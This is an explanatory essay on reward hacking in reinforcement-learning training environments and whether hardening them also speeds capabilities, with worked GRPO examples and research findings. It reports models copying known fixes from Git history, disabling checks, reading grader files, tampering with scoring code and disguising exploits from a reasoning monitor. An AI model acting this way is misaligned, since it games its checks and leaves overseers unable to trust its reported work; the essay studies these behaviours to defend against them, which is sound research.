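# Should safety researchers build ungameable training environments if the same work speeds up AI capabilities?

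## Training environments, reward hacking and the question at issue

In reinforcement learning (RL), an AI model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training changes the model so that attempts like the higher-scored ones become more likely. AI developers use RL to teach language models to write software, run commands and do office work. The scoring usually has flaws, models find some of them, and training then rewards the exploit as if it were real work. Repairing these flaws seems to be a natural job for AI safety researchers, but it also makes training more effective, so it may speed up the capabilities that worry them.

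### One bug and two ways to pass

Astropy, a Python library for astronomers, once had a bug in how it read tables in a text format called QDP. QDP commands can be in upper or lower case, but Astropy accepted only capitals, so a file containing the line `read serr 1 2` made it stop with an error. The bug is in SWE-bench Verified, a test set for coding models. According to Epoch AI, a research institute, the set consists of 500 real bug fixes from twelve popular Python projects. The model gets the bug report and the code from before the fix, and it can edit files and run commands. When it stops, a test suite runs, and the attempt succeeds if every test passes. Many RL training tasks have the same form.

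*Maco-RL* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows two attempts at this bug by a model in training. At step 20 of training, the model changed a single search pattern and stopped once the eight tests it could see had passed, but its fix failed a ninth test that it could not see. At step 180, the model also changed how the reader classifies lines and recognises missing values, tried some edge cases of its own, and passed all nine tests, which is the kind of improvement that RL's designers want.

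A model can get nine out of nine more easily by copying the official fix. Astropy's maintainers fixed this bug long ago, and their fix is in the project's version history. People who build such tasks usually copy the whole project and reset it to the point just before the fix. As Gui (2026) explains in *Coding or Cheating?*, resetting only moves a pointer, and Git, the version-control program, keeps the later changes in storage until someone prunes them. If the builder forgets to prune them, the model can still print the fix. Zhang and colleagues saw a model do this on a similar task from Django, a web framework. It called up the fix with `git show`, edited the function in question and checked the result.

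The grader gives both kinds of attempt the same score, so training strengthens both the habit of working out where the reader depends on case and the habit of searching the history for somebody else's answer.

The setting in which the model acts (files, tools, installed software), together with its tasks and graders, is a *training environment*. A *task* is an instruction plus a way to check the result, and the *grader* is whatever turns an attempt into a reward: a test suite here, elsewhere often a second model that judges the work. The leftover history is a *loophole*, a flaw that lets an attempt earn reward without solving the task. Using it is *reward hacking*. Finding and closing loopholes is *hardening*. (Usage in the industry is looser than this. Barber and Denain, who gathered answers from 18 people at environment companies and AI developers for Epoch AI in early 2026, found the line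 between "environment" and "task" fuzzy.)

A model can exploit a loophole even when no answer has leaked. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, gave OpenAI's o4-mini a bug to fix in which a built-in check failed because some keys and values overlapped. The model commented out the check. The tests then passed with the overlap still there, because the designers wanted the issue fixed but the grader measured only whether the unit tests passed. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists other shortcuts in coding tasks, including fetching the fix from the web, weakening a test's assertions and changing the configuration that decides which tests run.

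Hardening an environment against the known cases is mostly routine cleanup. Zhang and colleagues deleted the revealing history, the leftover build files, the installed copies of the target project and the parallel source folders. They also isolated and restored the test files, so that a model's edits to them could not affect its score.

This work is also hard to finish. At the AI company Poolside, a model in an RL run gained 20% over one weekend on SWE-Bench Pro, a test set of the same type, and reached about 64%, enough for first place on the public leaderboard. Adams, Patankar and Martin (2026), in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, traced the jump to unpruned history. On one task from the software project Ansible, the model had searched every branch for a function name, found the commit with the fix and printed it in full. They pruned the history, but the model then tried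 to copy projects afresh from GitHub, the site that hosts them. Blocking GitHub was difficult because other parts of the set-up needed it, and where they did block it, the model searched package registries and web archives. Cutting off the web altogether would not have worked either, because some tasks require it.

### What "ungameable" can mean

In its strictest sense the word describes a grader that no behaviour whatever could exploit. Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, made this precise in 2022. In RL theory a *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation; a language model is, in effect, a policy. Write $J_{\text{true}}(\pi)$ for the average reward that a policy $\pi$ would earn if the reward measured exactly what the designer wants, and $J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi)$ for the average it earns from the actual grader, the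 proxy. The two rewards are *hackable*, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi').$$

In words, switching from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ raises the score but makes the work worse. If the set contains no such pair, the proxy is *unhackable*.

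Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although the owner would rather have two clean rooms than one. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom but ignores the kitchen is not hackable, because no choice of rooms scores higher than another while being worse for the owner.

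However, the second proxy stops being safe if the robot can clean a room with some probability, instead of either always or never cleaning it. For example, one policy might always clean only the attic, while another cleans the attic nine times in ten and the kitchen every time. The proxy gives the first policy 1 and the second 0.9, but the owner gets 1 clean room from the first and an average of 1.9 from the second.

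Skalse and colleagues prove that this is the general situation. Over the set of all stochastic policies (those that act with probabilities), two reward functions are unhackable only if one of them gives every policy the same value or both rank all policies identically. In their setting, a policy's value is the sum of the rewards for each action in each state, weighted by how often the policy takes that action there. Each reward function therefore has one direction in the space of possible behaviour in which value rises fastest. If these directions differ for two reward functions, some small change in behaviour raises value under one and lowers it under the other, and a policy with freely adjustable probabilities can make that change. The theorem holds for any set of policies with some volume in this space, so it still applies when only policies that already score well are considered.

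There is an exception for finite lists of policies, where a non-trivial unhackable proxy always exists if the policies' patterns of behaviour do not all lie on a single line. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) added that condition as a correction. The exception is little help with language models, since RL works by making small changes to their probabilities.

By this standard no realistic test suite is ungameable. Nine tests are a proxy for "Astropy reads QDP files correctly", and they don't rank every possible policy as Astropy's maintainers would. But Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict". It counts any misranked pair of policies, even pairs that training would never come near, and they stress that a hackable reward is far from a guarantee of hacking. Their results also cover only finite environments with a simple form of reward. They conclude that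 designers must prevent hacking by limiting which policies are possible or how hard training optimizes the score. Deleting the Git history resembles the first approach, because it removes one way of exploiting the nine tests without improving the tests themselves.

An engineer therefore needs to know which flaws a particular model will reach. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, argues that an imperfect proxy does not by itself make hacking inevitable, because which exploits turn up depends on the behaviour within the model's reach, the search procedure and the budget. To see the effect of the budget, suppose a model tries a certain trick once in 10,000 attempts. An inspection of 100 attempts has about a 1% chance of catching it, but a training run of a million attempts will reward it about a hundred times, and the model will soon use it more often.

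Measurements on finished models support the same conclusion. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain's 2026 post for the coding-software company Cursor, compared scores on SWE-Bench Pro with and without access to the project history and the open web. Removing access to both lowered the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 by less than one point. The score of the later Opus 4.8, at its maximum effort setting, fell by 14.1 points (from 87.1% to 73.0%), and that of Cursor's own Composer 2.5 fell by 20.7. The same tasks with the same leaks were close to ungameable for Opus 4.6 but easy for the other two models to game. Effort affected the gap less consistently. On a related test set, the gap for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 grew from 1.1 to 3.4 points between medium and very high effort, while for Opus 4.8 it was larger at low effort than at medium and largest at maximum.

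Jain's audit also found that 63% of Opus 4.8's successful fixes on SWE-Bench Pro came from retrieving the known answer. Those fixes covered roughly 55 of every 100 tasks, but closing the leaks lowered the model's score by only 14 points. The model could apparently have solved most of those bugs unaided, which suggests that models exploit loopholes even on tasks within their ability.

Gui pruned the history, cut off the network and gave nine models hard tasks. Every model except Opus 4.8 still went looking for the answer, mostly on the hardest tasks. Yet Opus 4.8 had looked up many answers in Jain's tests. The two investigations used different tasks, tools and instructions, and Jain notes that the wording of the prompt changes how often models try to cheat. So even "relative to a model" is too coarse, because a model's conduct in one environment is weak evidence of its conduct in another.

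In practice, an *ungameable environment* is one in which the model in training finds no loophole with the tools and attempts it has. This is a matter of degree, and a stronger model can find loopholes that a weaker one missed. Developers must also first decide what counts as cheating, which is not always obvious. Adams and colleagues describe a graphics task on which a model searched for similar problems and found, on a programmer's website, the program that had inspired the task, though the task was not a direct copy of it. They would not dismiss this outright as cheating, because relating a problem to similar, already solved ones is a key skill in software engineering.

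### The dispute

The safety argument for hardening environments concerns what a model learns when cheating raises its score. It may learn only a trick, such as looking in the Git history. The more worrying possibility is that it learns *reward-seeking*, a disposition to pursue high scores whatever the task was meant to achieve. A model with that disposition would look for other flaws after someone pruned the history. Gui interprets the models' fruitless searches in the hardened environment in roughly this way, as a shortcut they had learned in leaky training environments. Gui did not train the models, however, and could not observe what had taught them to search. If this interpretation is right, closing loopholes before training prevents a habit that is hard to remove afterwards.

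The objection is that hardening also makes RL work better. A model that copies fixes gets little practice at finding bugs, and loose grading can ruin a training run. Zhang and colleagues used a judging model to grade office tasks, and it penalised broken tool calls too lightly. At step 93, one attempt received the full reward although the software had rejected 90 malformed calls in its 144 turns. By step 95, all 256 office attempts then in use contained such rejections, and the reward collapsed soon after. The researchers restarted from earlier versions of the model three times, each time with stricter rules. Training stayed stable only after they made the first malformed call end an attempt with zero reward. They made these repairs, which are a form of hardening, to get a more capable model.

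Commercial teams therefore have their own reasons to do this work. The people Barber and Denain questioned named robustness against reward hacking more consistently than any other mark of quality, and one said that "high reward must mean the task was actually solved, not hacked". A bad task can also waste more money than it cost to make. Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000 to make, while Mechanize, a company that builds environments, estimates that a developer spends about $2,400 on computing per task during training.

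Whether safety researchers should help build ungameable environments depends on several quantities, and people who disagree may simply be assuming different values for them. One is the capability effect, meaning how much a model gains when its environments have fewer loopholes. When the motive for the work was safety, that gain is a *capability spillover*. It counts against the work for anyone who aims at *differential progress*, which means advancing protective work faster than the capabilities it has to protect against. The capability effect has to be weighed against the safety effect, meaning how far hardening the environments changes a model's dispositions beyond removing one trick, and whether a measure that takes less effort would do as well.

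Both effects shrink if the work would have happened anyway. A person's *additionality* is the share of the work that would not have happened without them. A researcher who closes a loophole that the developer's own staff would have closed a week later adds a week of extra safety and extra speed, and uses time that could have gone to other work. The effects also depend on who can use the work. A repair inside one company's private training system helps that company, while an environment published by a safety group is available to every developer, including those that take the fewest precautions with the models they train in it.

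## How closing a loophole changes what the model learns

Hardening affects both safety and capabilities through the calculation that turns a batch of scores into a change in the model. A common form is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model and which developers of many open models have since adopted. GRPO compares each attempt's score with those of other attempts at the same task, rather than with an outside standard.

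### One update, step by step

The model makes a group of attempts, and the grader gives attempt $i$ a reward $r_i$, here 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. If $\mu$ is the mean of the group's rewards and $\sigma$ is their standard deviation, the *advantage* of that attempt is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

A language model writes an attempt one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token. The update raises the probability of tokens in attempts with a positive advantage and lowers it for tokens in attempts with a negative one, in proportion to the advantage. All tokens in an attempt share the same advantage, so if a model prints the official fix with `git show` and then edits the function, training strengthens the `git show` command as much as the edit.

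Suppose a model makes 64 attempts at a bug like the one in Astropy. Four attempts solve it, 12 copy the fix from the project's history, and 48 fail. Since 16 attempts pass, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. If someone had deleted the history beforehand and the model had made the same 64 attempts, the 12 that looked for the fix there would have failed, lowering the mean to 0.0625 and the standard deviation to 0.242.

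| Type of attempt | Number | Advantage, loophole open | Advantage, loophole closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves the task | 4 | +1.73 | +3.87 |
| Tries the exploit | 12 | +1.73 | −0.26 |
| Fails in some other way | 48 | −0.58 | −0.26 |

With the loophole open, three quarters of the upward push goes to copying, because there are three copied fixes for every real one. Closing the loophole makes the push on copying slightly negative and more than doubles the push on each real fix. An engineer cannot make one change without the other, which is why hardening is dual-use.

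The doubling depends on the formula, though. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) also analyses Dr. GRPO, a variant that subtracts the group mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Under that variant, the push on an honest solution rises only from +0.75 to +0.94, while the push on copying still falls from +0.75 to −0.06. So the example is good evidence that hardening stops the reinforcement of cheating, but it is a poor guide to how much capability a developer gains, which has to be measured on real training runs.

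If nobody closes the loophole, copying gains ground with every update. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, treat a model's possible answers to a task as a handful of competing strategies and derive how GRPO shifts probability among them. When the grader rewards several strategies, the one that was most common at the start eventually crowds out the others, since a strategy that turns up more often collects more updates. Rad and colleagues had several correct solutions in mind, but a grader that passes copied and original fixes alike puts them in the same position. With the shares from the example, their equations have copying gain probability almost five times as fast as solving at first, although it is only three times as common. Solving also gains for a while, at the expense of the failures, and later loses out to copying. (The equations treat strategies as separate, whereas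 a real network reuses the same skills across many of them, so this is a tendency and not a forecast.)

### When no attempt is honest

Without the four honest solutions, 12 of the 64 attempts copy the fix and 52 fail. While the loophole is open, each copied fix has an advantage of +2.08, so the model learns to copy. If the loophole is closed, every attempt scores 0, which is also the mean, so every advantage is 0. Training then no longer reinforces cheating, but it teaches the model nothing else, and the computing time for all 64 attempts is wasted. More training on the same task wouldn't help because, as Rad and colleagues point out, updates in this kind of RL can strengthen only strategies that the model already tries occasionally.

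A sound grader is therefore no use without a task of the right difficulty. Several of the people Barber and Denain questioned wanted a pass rate of at least 2–3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. One suggested mixing tasks with pass rates of 0%, 5% and 30%, because the impossible ones become learnable as the model improves. The same person suggested dropping a task once its pass rate reaches about 70%. In the equations of Rad and colleagues, if $p$ is the probability of failure and the grader is perfect, $p$ falls at a speed proportional to $[p(1-p)]^{3/2}$, which is greatest when $p$ is one half. The model improves almost nine times as fast on a task it solves half the time as on one it solves once in sixteen attempts. Each rare success has a large advantage, but there are too few of them to make up the difference.

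Loopholes also distort these pass rates. The task in the example has an apparent pass rate of 25% but a real one of about 6%. If copying pushed the apparent rate to 70%, a developer who followed the rule above would retire the task as mastered even though the model had hardly ever solved it. Closing the loophole therefore also helps capability by improving the choice of tasks.

Closing a loophole can also make a grader reject correct solutions. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of grader errors, describes an audit in which language models wrote new tests to close gaps in coding tasks. The new tests were defective 61.9% of the time and rejected the official fix. When only four of 64 attempts are honest solutions, a test that rejects those four as well leaves the model with nothing to learn from.

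### Why random errors do less harm

Graders also make mistakes that no model can exploit. A checker for maths answers may reject "0.5" because its answer key lists "1/2", and a judging model may mark a correct proof wrong. Several papers from 2025 and 2026 analyse how such mistakes affect training.

Let $r^*$ be 1 if an attempt really solves the task and 0 if it does not. The true positive rate (TPR) is the probability that the grader passes a correct attempt, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the probability that it passes an incorrect one. Assume that these probabilities depend on nothing else about the attempt. The expected reward is then TPR for a correct attempt and FPR for an incorrect one, or in one formula

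$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid r^*] = \text{FPR} + (\text{TPR} - \text{FPR})\, r^*$$

If a share $s$ of the group is correct, the expected group mean is $\text{FPR} + (\text{TPR} - \text{FPR})\, s$. Subtracting it gives the expected un-normalised advantage:

$$\mathbb{E}[r - \text{mean}] = (\text{TPR} - \text{FPR})(r^* - s)$$

The last bracket is what a perfect grader would have produced. Random errors therefore multiply the signal by TPR − FPR, which statisticians call Youden's $J$. As long as $J$ is positive, the signal still points in the right direction. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) derive the first formula in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, and El Mansouri and colleagues prove the corresponding result for the update itself. Dividing by the standard deviation adds another factor, because noise also changes the spread of the scores.

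Real graders differ a good deal in $J$. According to Gupta and Joshi, Cai and colleagues tested two graders on MATH-500, a set of maths problems. A rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of the correct answers and passed no wrong ones, so its $J$ is about 0.90. A judging model rejected 16.2% of the correct answers and passed 33.6% of the wrong ones, so its $J$ is about 0.50.

Rad and colleagues show that the model improves when $J$ is above zero, drifts when it is zero, and gets worse when it is below zero. They checked this by training a small model on Python problems with artificial random errors, and its accuracy on held-out problems changed direction where they had predicted. They also argue that noise affects only the speed of learning, so that training with a grader whose $J$ is 0.5 takes about twice as many steps to reach the same result.

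El Mansouri and colleagues disagree with Rad and colleagues about the accuracy a model ends up with. Many RL set-ups penalise the model for straying far from its original version, and under that penalty a weaker reward signal leads to lower final accuracy. In El Mansouri's runs, a small model reached 74.3% on grade-school maths with clean rewards, but only 48.4% when the grader passed 40% of wrong answers and rejected half of the right ones. Gupta and Joshi reconcile the two results by pointing out that Rad and colleagues assume training without the penalty, which seems right. Random grading errors can therefore lower accuracy, but they don't teach the model to cheat.

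### Why loopholes do more

A loophole breaks the derivation's assumption, because whether the grader errs then depends on what the attempt contains. Cai and colleagues say their model doesn't cover such errors. The grader in the worked example passes all 4 correct attempts and 12 of the 60 incorrect ones, so TPR is 100%, FPR is 20% and $J$ is 0.8. By that measure, it is a better grader than the judging model on MATH-500, and the formula predicts only slightly slower learning.

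The prediction is exact for the honest attempts, since 0.8 × 0.94 is 0.75, but it is right only on average for the incorrect ones. If the false passes were random, every incorrect attempt would have an expected un-normalised push of −0.05, whatever it contained. With the leftover history, the push is +0.75 for each of the 12 copied fixes and −0.25 for each of the 48 other failures. The average is still −0.05, but training now reinforces copying and discourages the other failures. As the model copies more, copied fixes make up more of the incorrect attempts, the false positive rate climbs from 20% towards 100%, and $J$ shrinks towards zero. An error rate measured before training is of little use for predicting this change.

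In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) produced this effect with arithmetic problems such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They added various errors to an exact grader. Random errors mostly delayed learning. Even rejecting every correct answer in English caused only a delay, because one model learned to reply in Chinese. But when the grader accepted near misses, its false positive rate was close to 100% by about step 50. Because almost every attempt then passed, the advantages vanished, and accuracy stopped rising well below the level reached with the exact grader.

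Gupta and Joshi also had the grader pass any answer that contained a particular word. Accuracy levelled off at 64.3% with "Certainly" but fell to 0.6% with "python", compared with 85.6% under the exact grader. The model had learned the habits that go with each word as well as the word itself. "Certainly" tends to open an ordinary worked solution, whereas "python" led the model to write code it could not run and then make up the output.

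### Rare exploits and badly pitched tasks

Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), a report from a company that offers RL training as a service, is evidence against leaving an exploit alone because a model almost never tries it. Its researchers trained a model with one billion parameters (very small by current standards) to write stories about an ancient forest, and secretly rewarded it for using a certain word. "Forgotten" appeared in 7.8% of stories before training and in half of them after 11 steps. "Copper" started at 0.31% and took 45 steps to reach half. "Tuesday" started at 0.16%, about one story in 600, and had reached 47.7% when training stopped at step 100. The researchers conclude that no exploit is too rare for RL to find, though rarer ones take longer to take hold.

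That conclusion is a little too strong. In the experiments of Egashira and colleagues, rare triggers that usually accompanied wrong answers became even rarer and did no damage. The difference is probably due to how the rewards combine. In the forest stories, the secret word earned a bonus on top of the story's own score, so a story with the word always beat an equally good one without it. In the arithmetic problems, a correct answer already earned the full reward, so rare triggers were competing with correct answers that were becoming more common. Leaked Git history resembles the arithmetic case, because a copied fix scores no higher than one the model works out itself. A rare exploit of this kind should become rarer on tasks the model often solves and more common on tasks it almost never solves.

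Prime Intellect's second set of experiments fits this, at least at the hard end. The model wrote a short text on the benefits of exercise under rules such as "no commas" and "exactly five sentences", with a secret reward for the word "silver". The researchers varied only how the visible rules counted and recorded when the word appeared in half of the texts:

| Visible part of the reward | Steps until half the texts contained the word |
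|---|---|
| Must pass every rule (hardly ever achieved) | 38 |
| Only the easiest rule (always achieved) | 47 |
| Any one rule is enough (always achieved) | 51 |
| Average over all the rules | 58 |
| Average over seven rules | 77 |

The exploit spread fastest where the model could gain little or nothing more by working honestly, either because the task was too hard or because it already had full marks. Where the visible score could still improve, that score accounted for most of the differences between attempts, and the exploit spread more slowly.

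In another run the researchers added a visible rule against the letter "v", which "silver" contains. This made things worse, because the new rule was hard to satisfy and the secret reward was still there. Deleting the Git history stops copied fixes from earning anything, whereas the ban on "v" left the bonus in place and made honest work harder, so this result isn't an argument against hardening. Telling the model not to write about metals also backfired, bringing the exploit forward from step 64 to step 41, possibly because the instruction put related words in the model's context. These results come from tiny models and an artificial exploit, with one figure per setting and no spread across repeated runs, so the order of the settings matters more than the exact steps.

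In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) support the point about difficulty with a more realistic exploit. They gave two small models programming problems and the ability to tamper with the code that scored their solutions. On medium and hard problems, both models ended up tampering in most attempts. One model kept solving easier problems honestly, while the other, which found fewer correct solutions, still turned to tampering. Wu and Tang then limited how many correct attempts could count in each update, and the tighter the limit, the sooner both models tampered. So an environment builder who can't find every loophole can still reduce cheating by choosing tasks the model can solve. Such tasks also make training efficient, so this approach is no less dual-use than hardening.

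### When the product suffers and when it doesn't

In the worked example, closing the loophole affects both safety and capability. Whether a developer would notice the problem without help depends on how the exploit affects the finished model.

Exploiting some loopholes makes a model useless. Any accuracy test will expose a model that answers sums with invented program output, for example. Gupta and Joshi describe a training run in which the judging model gave credit for stock openings. After that run, 94% of the trained model's outputs were just the words "Thought Process:". In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt built four RL environments with flawed rewards. More capable agents typically earned higher scores while doing worse at the real goal, and in some cases performance on that goal dropped sharply past a certain level of capability. A developer that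 sees such failures has a strong commercial reason to find and close the loophole, whatever its views on safety.

Other loopholes leave the product looking fine. This can happen when the model can do the work anyway. In Jain's audit of Opus 4.8, for example, the model looked up many answers that it could apparently have worked out. It can also happen when the developer's own tests share the grader's weakness. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cover, models trained against a judge that reasons before scoring learned to write text that also fooled a stronger judge reserved for checking. That text won 89.6% of its comparisons on a creative-writing test.

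An experiment by Egashira and colleagues shows that a model can become more accurate and still cheat. They brought back the exact grader for some of the training steps. Using it at every tenth step got one model past its plateau, and using it at every second step prevented the collapse with "python". In most cases, however, the model kept producing the trigger alongside correct working. A developer who mixed a few sound environments with leaky ones might likewise get a model that does well on honest tests but still uses the exploit whenever it might work.

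Repairing loopholes like these gives the developer little measurable capability, so the developer has less reason to do it. The safety case for closing them then depends on what the exploit has taught the model, including whether the habit spreads to wider misconduct. Some loopholes teach the model nothing. Gupta and Joshi report that weak tests on a set of simple Python problems inflated the training reward by 8.4 points but changed accuracy on held-out problems by only 0.2. The false passes did not become more common over 800 steps, so the model had evidently not learned to seek them out. Accuracy alone cannot distinguish this harmless case from one where the model can solve the problems but has also learned to look for loopholes. Telling them apart requires reading the model's attempts and counting how often it does this.

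## How much better environments raise capability

Closing a loophole pushes a model towards honest solutions, but researchers can't calculate from a single training update how much more capable the model will end up. To measure that, they have to train the same model twice on the same tasks, once with the loopholes open and once with them closed. Hardening a test set and running finished models on it takes far fewer resources. This doesn't measure the effect on capability, but it does show whether the hardened grader still accepts honest work, which it must do for a model to learn anything from it.

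### Hardening tested on finished models

Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gave 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek technical tasks to complete using a command line and a Python interpreter. The models had to process data and fit a small model to it, trace faults through server logs, speed up programs and rebuild datasets from scattered files. A grader outside the models' reach recomputed the right answer, and a separate set of rules searched the activity logs for cheating, so a run could count as both correct and an exploit. One task was to pick out certain request numbers from a 50 MB log, and an honest solution took about eight tool calls. OpenAI's o3 finished in two by using a grader file it found in a neighbouring folder, which already contained the numbers.

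Thaman then hardened the tasks in four ways: moving the grader's files out of reach, randomising intermediate outputs, checking each step, and protecting the grader behind strict rules about what it accepts. The share of runs with an exploit fell from 6.5% to 0.8%. Any one of the four measures alone left it between 3.8% and 5.2%. Task success was 83.2% before hardening and 82.8% afterwards, a difference well within chance. (The rates that Thaman lists for the 13 models average 4.6%, so the 6.5% presumably includes harder or chained versions of the tasks.)

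The steady success rate is weaker evidence than it looks. Exploits appeared in only 6.5% of runs, so success could hardly have fallen by more than about six points, even if every exploit had produced a correct answer that the model couldn't have reached honestly. And many exploits didn't produce a correct answer. For example, DeepSeek-R1-Zero invented accuracy figures for a model it had never trained, and the hidden recomputation would have failed that report with or without hardening. Most importantly, Thaman didn't train the models, so they had the same weights in both conditions. Hardening limited their opportunities to exploit the environment without changing their abilities.

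One comparison in Thaman's data comes closer to showing the effects of training. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero were trained from the same base model, but DeepSeek used much more RL to train R1-Zero. R1-Zero succeeded slightly more often than V3 (81.2% against 77.8%) and cheated far more often (13.9% against 0.6%). That fits the idea that RL in gameable environments teaches both skills and exploits. But all of the training after the base model differed between the two, and there is no third version trained in hardened environments to compare them with.

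Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, tested hardening against models that were trying to cheat. They had a single language model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna, attack the grader, patch the weakness it had found and then attack again. On 102 command-line tasks from the test set Terminal Bench, Claude Opus 5 managed to cheat in 69.9% of attempts before hardening and 12.1% afterwards. Its honest solve rate slipped from 93.1% to 91.2%, and the other two models tested also stayed within about two points of where they had started. (Opus 5 could still cheat in 63.1% of attempts if it was allowed to read the grader's code.)

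Honest solutions still worked after the patches because each patch had to pass three checks: a review, a replay of known good solutions, and a fresh attempt at the task. When Zeng and colleagues made a single round of repairs without these checks, Opus 5's honest solve rate fell to 83.0%, compared with 93.8% with them. Hardening without the checks would therefore have removed about one in nine of a model's honest successes during training.

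Their work also gives an idea of how common loopholes are. They told three leading models to cheat on 1,860 tasks from five public test sets, without showing them the graders' code, and found exploits in 22% of the tasks. Developers' private training tasks may have more or fewer loopholes, and a model in training may never find some of the exploits that a model finds when told to cheat.

### The same tasks with loopholes open and closed

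Lu, Mao and colleagues at the Chinese company Tencent made a direct comparison in *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents* (2026). They used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B, a small open model with four billion parameters, on 256 coding tasks that each had a loophole. In some tasks, the model could edit the tests. In others, it could read a file of expected answers, or redefine when two results count as equal so that any output matched. In one run, the loopholes were left in place for 160 steps.

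In another run, a detector looked for signs of cheating in how passing attempts behaved when run, and a larger model wrote a patch for each task it flagged. A patch took effect only if it blocked the exploit and known good solutions still passed. The system copied successful patches to similar tasks, so eleven original patches were enough to secure all 256. This took about half an hour on one graphics processor, though it helped that the researchers had built the tasks in eight families with shared flaws.

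They then gave both models 120 new tasks, eight attempts at each, and used a separate and stricter check to count real solutions:

| | Before RL | After RL, loopholes open | After RL, loopholes repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that really solved the task | 9.1% | 9.5% | 19.7% |
| Tasks really solved at least once in eight attempts | 24.2% | 21.7% | 46.7% |
| Attempts that passed by cheating | 0% | 83.0% | 0% |

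RL barely improved the rate of real solutions when the loopholes were open, but doubled it once they were repaired. The tests that came with the tasks would have counted cheats as well as real solutions, giving a pass rate of about 92% for the model trained with the loopholes open and about 20% for the model trained after the repairs. A developer relying on tests with the same flaws would have chosen the worse model.

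The doubling probably overstates the difference in ability, though. The 120 new tasks also had loopholes, and an attempt that passes by cheating doesn't count as a real solution, even if the model could have solved the task. The first model's 9.5% therefore reflects how often it tried to solve the tasks without cheating, as well as its ability to solve them. Jain's audit of Opus 4.8 had the same problem.

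A further 64 tasks, with loopholes unlike those in training, are a fairer test. On these, the model from the leaky run cheated in only 26% of attempts. It solved 42.4% legitimately, compared with 36.9% before RL and 54.1% for the model from the repaired run. Leaky training therefore raised the legitimate solve rate by about a third as much as repaired training did.

The size of the gain also depends on what a developer would have done otherwise. Lu and colleagues tried leaving the loopholes in place and either withholding reward from attempts that a monitor flagged or excluding them from the training update. This failed when the monitor read the model's reasoning and comments, because the model learned to disguise its exploits there. With three versions that judged only the code or its behavior when executed, the model solved 38% to 40% of the 120 tasks at least once, compared with 21.7%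 with no countermeasure and 46.7% with repair. So most of the improvement came from no longer rewarding cheating, which doesn't require repairing the tasks. For a developer that already has good monitoring, repairing the environments would have added roughly seven points instead of 25. Per attempt, repair beat these three versions by only two to four points.

The gain also doesn't grow in proportion to the number of tasks repaired. When Lu and colleagues looked for loopholes only before training and patched each task separately, they fixed nine of the 256 tasks, and the model ended up no better than with no repairs. When they also copied patches to similar tasks before training, they fixed 192. The model then achieved four fifths of the full gain and rarely cheated, even on the 64 tasks that still had loopholes. This is probably because a model that learns to cheat on one task carries the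 habit over to others. A few repairs leave many tasks where it can learn to cheat, while many repairs prevent the habit from forming. An outside group that fixes a few of a developer's environments may therefore have almost no effect on capability, while one that helps a developer past some threshold could have a large effect.

There are several reasons not to expect gains this large at a leading developer. The model was small and had studied 3,000 examples of cheating before RL began. All its training tasks had loopholes, whereas Zeng and colleagues found them in about a fifth of the tasks they attacked. The 20 training runs covered at least 17 set-ups, so nearly every figure comes from a single run. The published error margins reflect variation between test tasks but not between runs. The gap between no repair and full repair is too large to be luck, but the seven-point gap between repair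 and monitoring could shrink or disappear in repeat runs.

At the other extreme, the weak Python tests in Gupta and Joshi's survey hardly affected accuracy. How much a loophole hurts capability seems to depend mainly on whether the exploit comes to dominate the model's behavior, which is more likely on hard tasks. Lu and colleagues saw early cheating emerge 2.4 times as fast on the hardest tasks as on the easiest. With repairs, the solve rate on those hardest tasks rose more than eightfold. Thaman likewise found that every model cheated more on harder versions of the tasks, although the opportunities to cheat were the same. Developers want hard tasks because models have the most left to learn from them, so loopholes probably do more damage in a developer's most valuable environments than an average over all its tasks would suggest.

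### What a gameable task wastes

The economic argument starts from the computing time that a developer spends on each task. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, set it out for Mechanize, the company behind the figure of $2,400 per task. They multiplied three numbers. An attempt at a demanding task would soon take about 500,000 tokens, a token would cost \$15 per million (the price that xAI charged customers for output from its model Grok 4), and the model would make 64 attempts:

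$$500{,}000 \times \frac{\$15}{1{,}000{,}000} \times 64 = \$480$$

Developers use a task in several training runs, and five uses bring the total cost to \$2,400. That figure is a forecast from August 2025, when attempts averaged around 100,000 tokens and the total was about \$500. The forecast assumed that attempts would become five times as long within a year.

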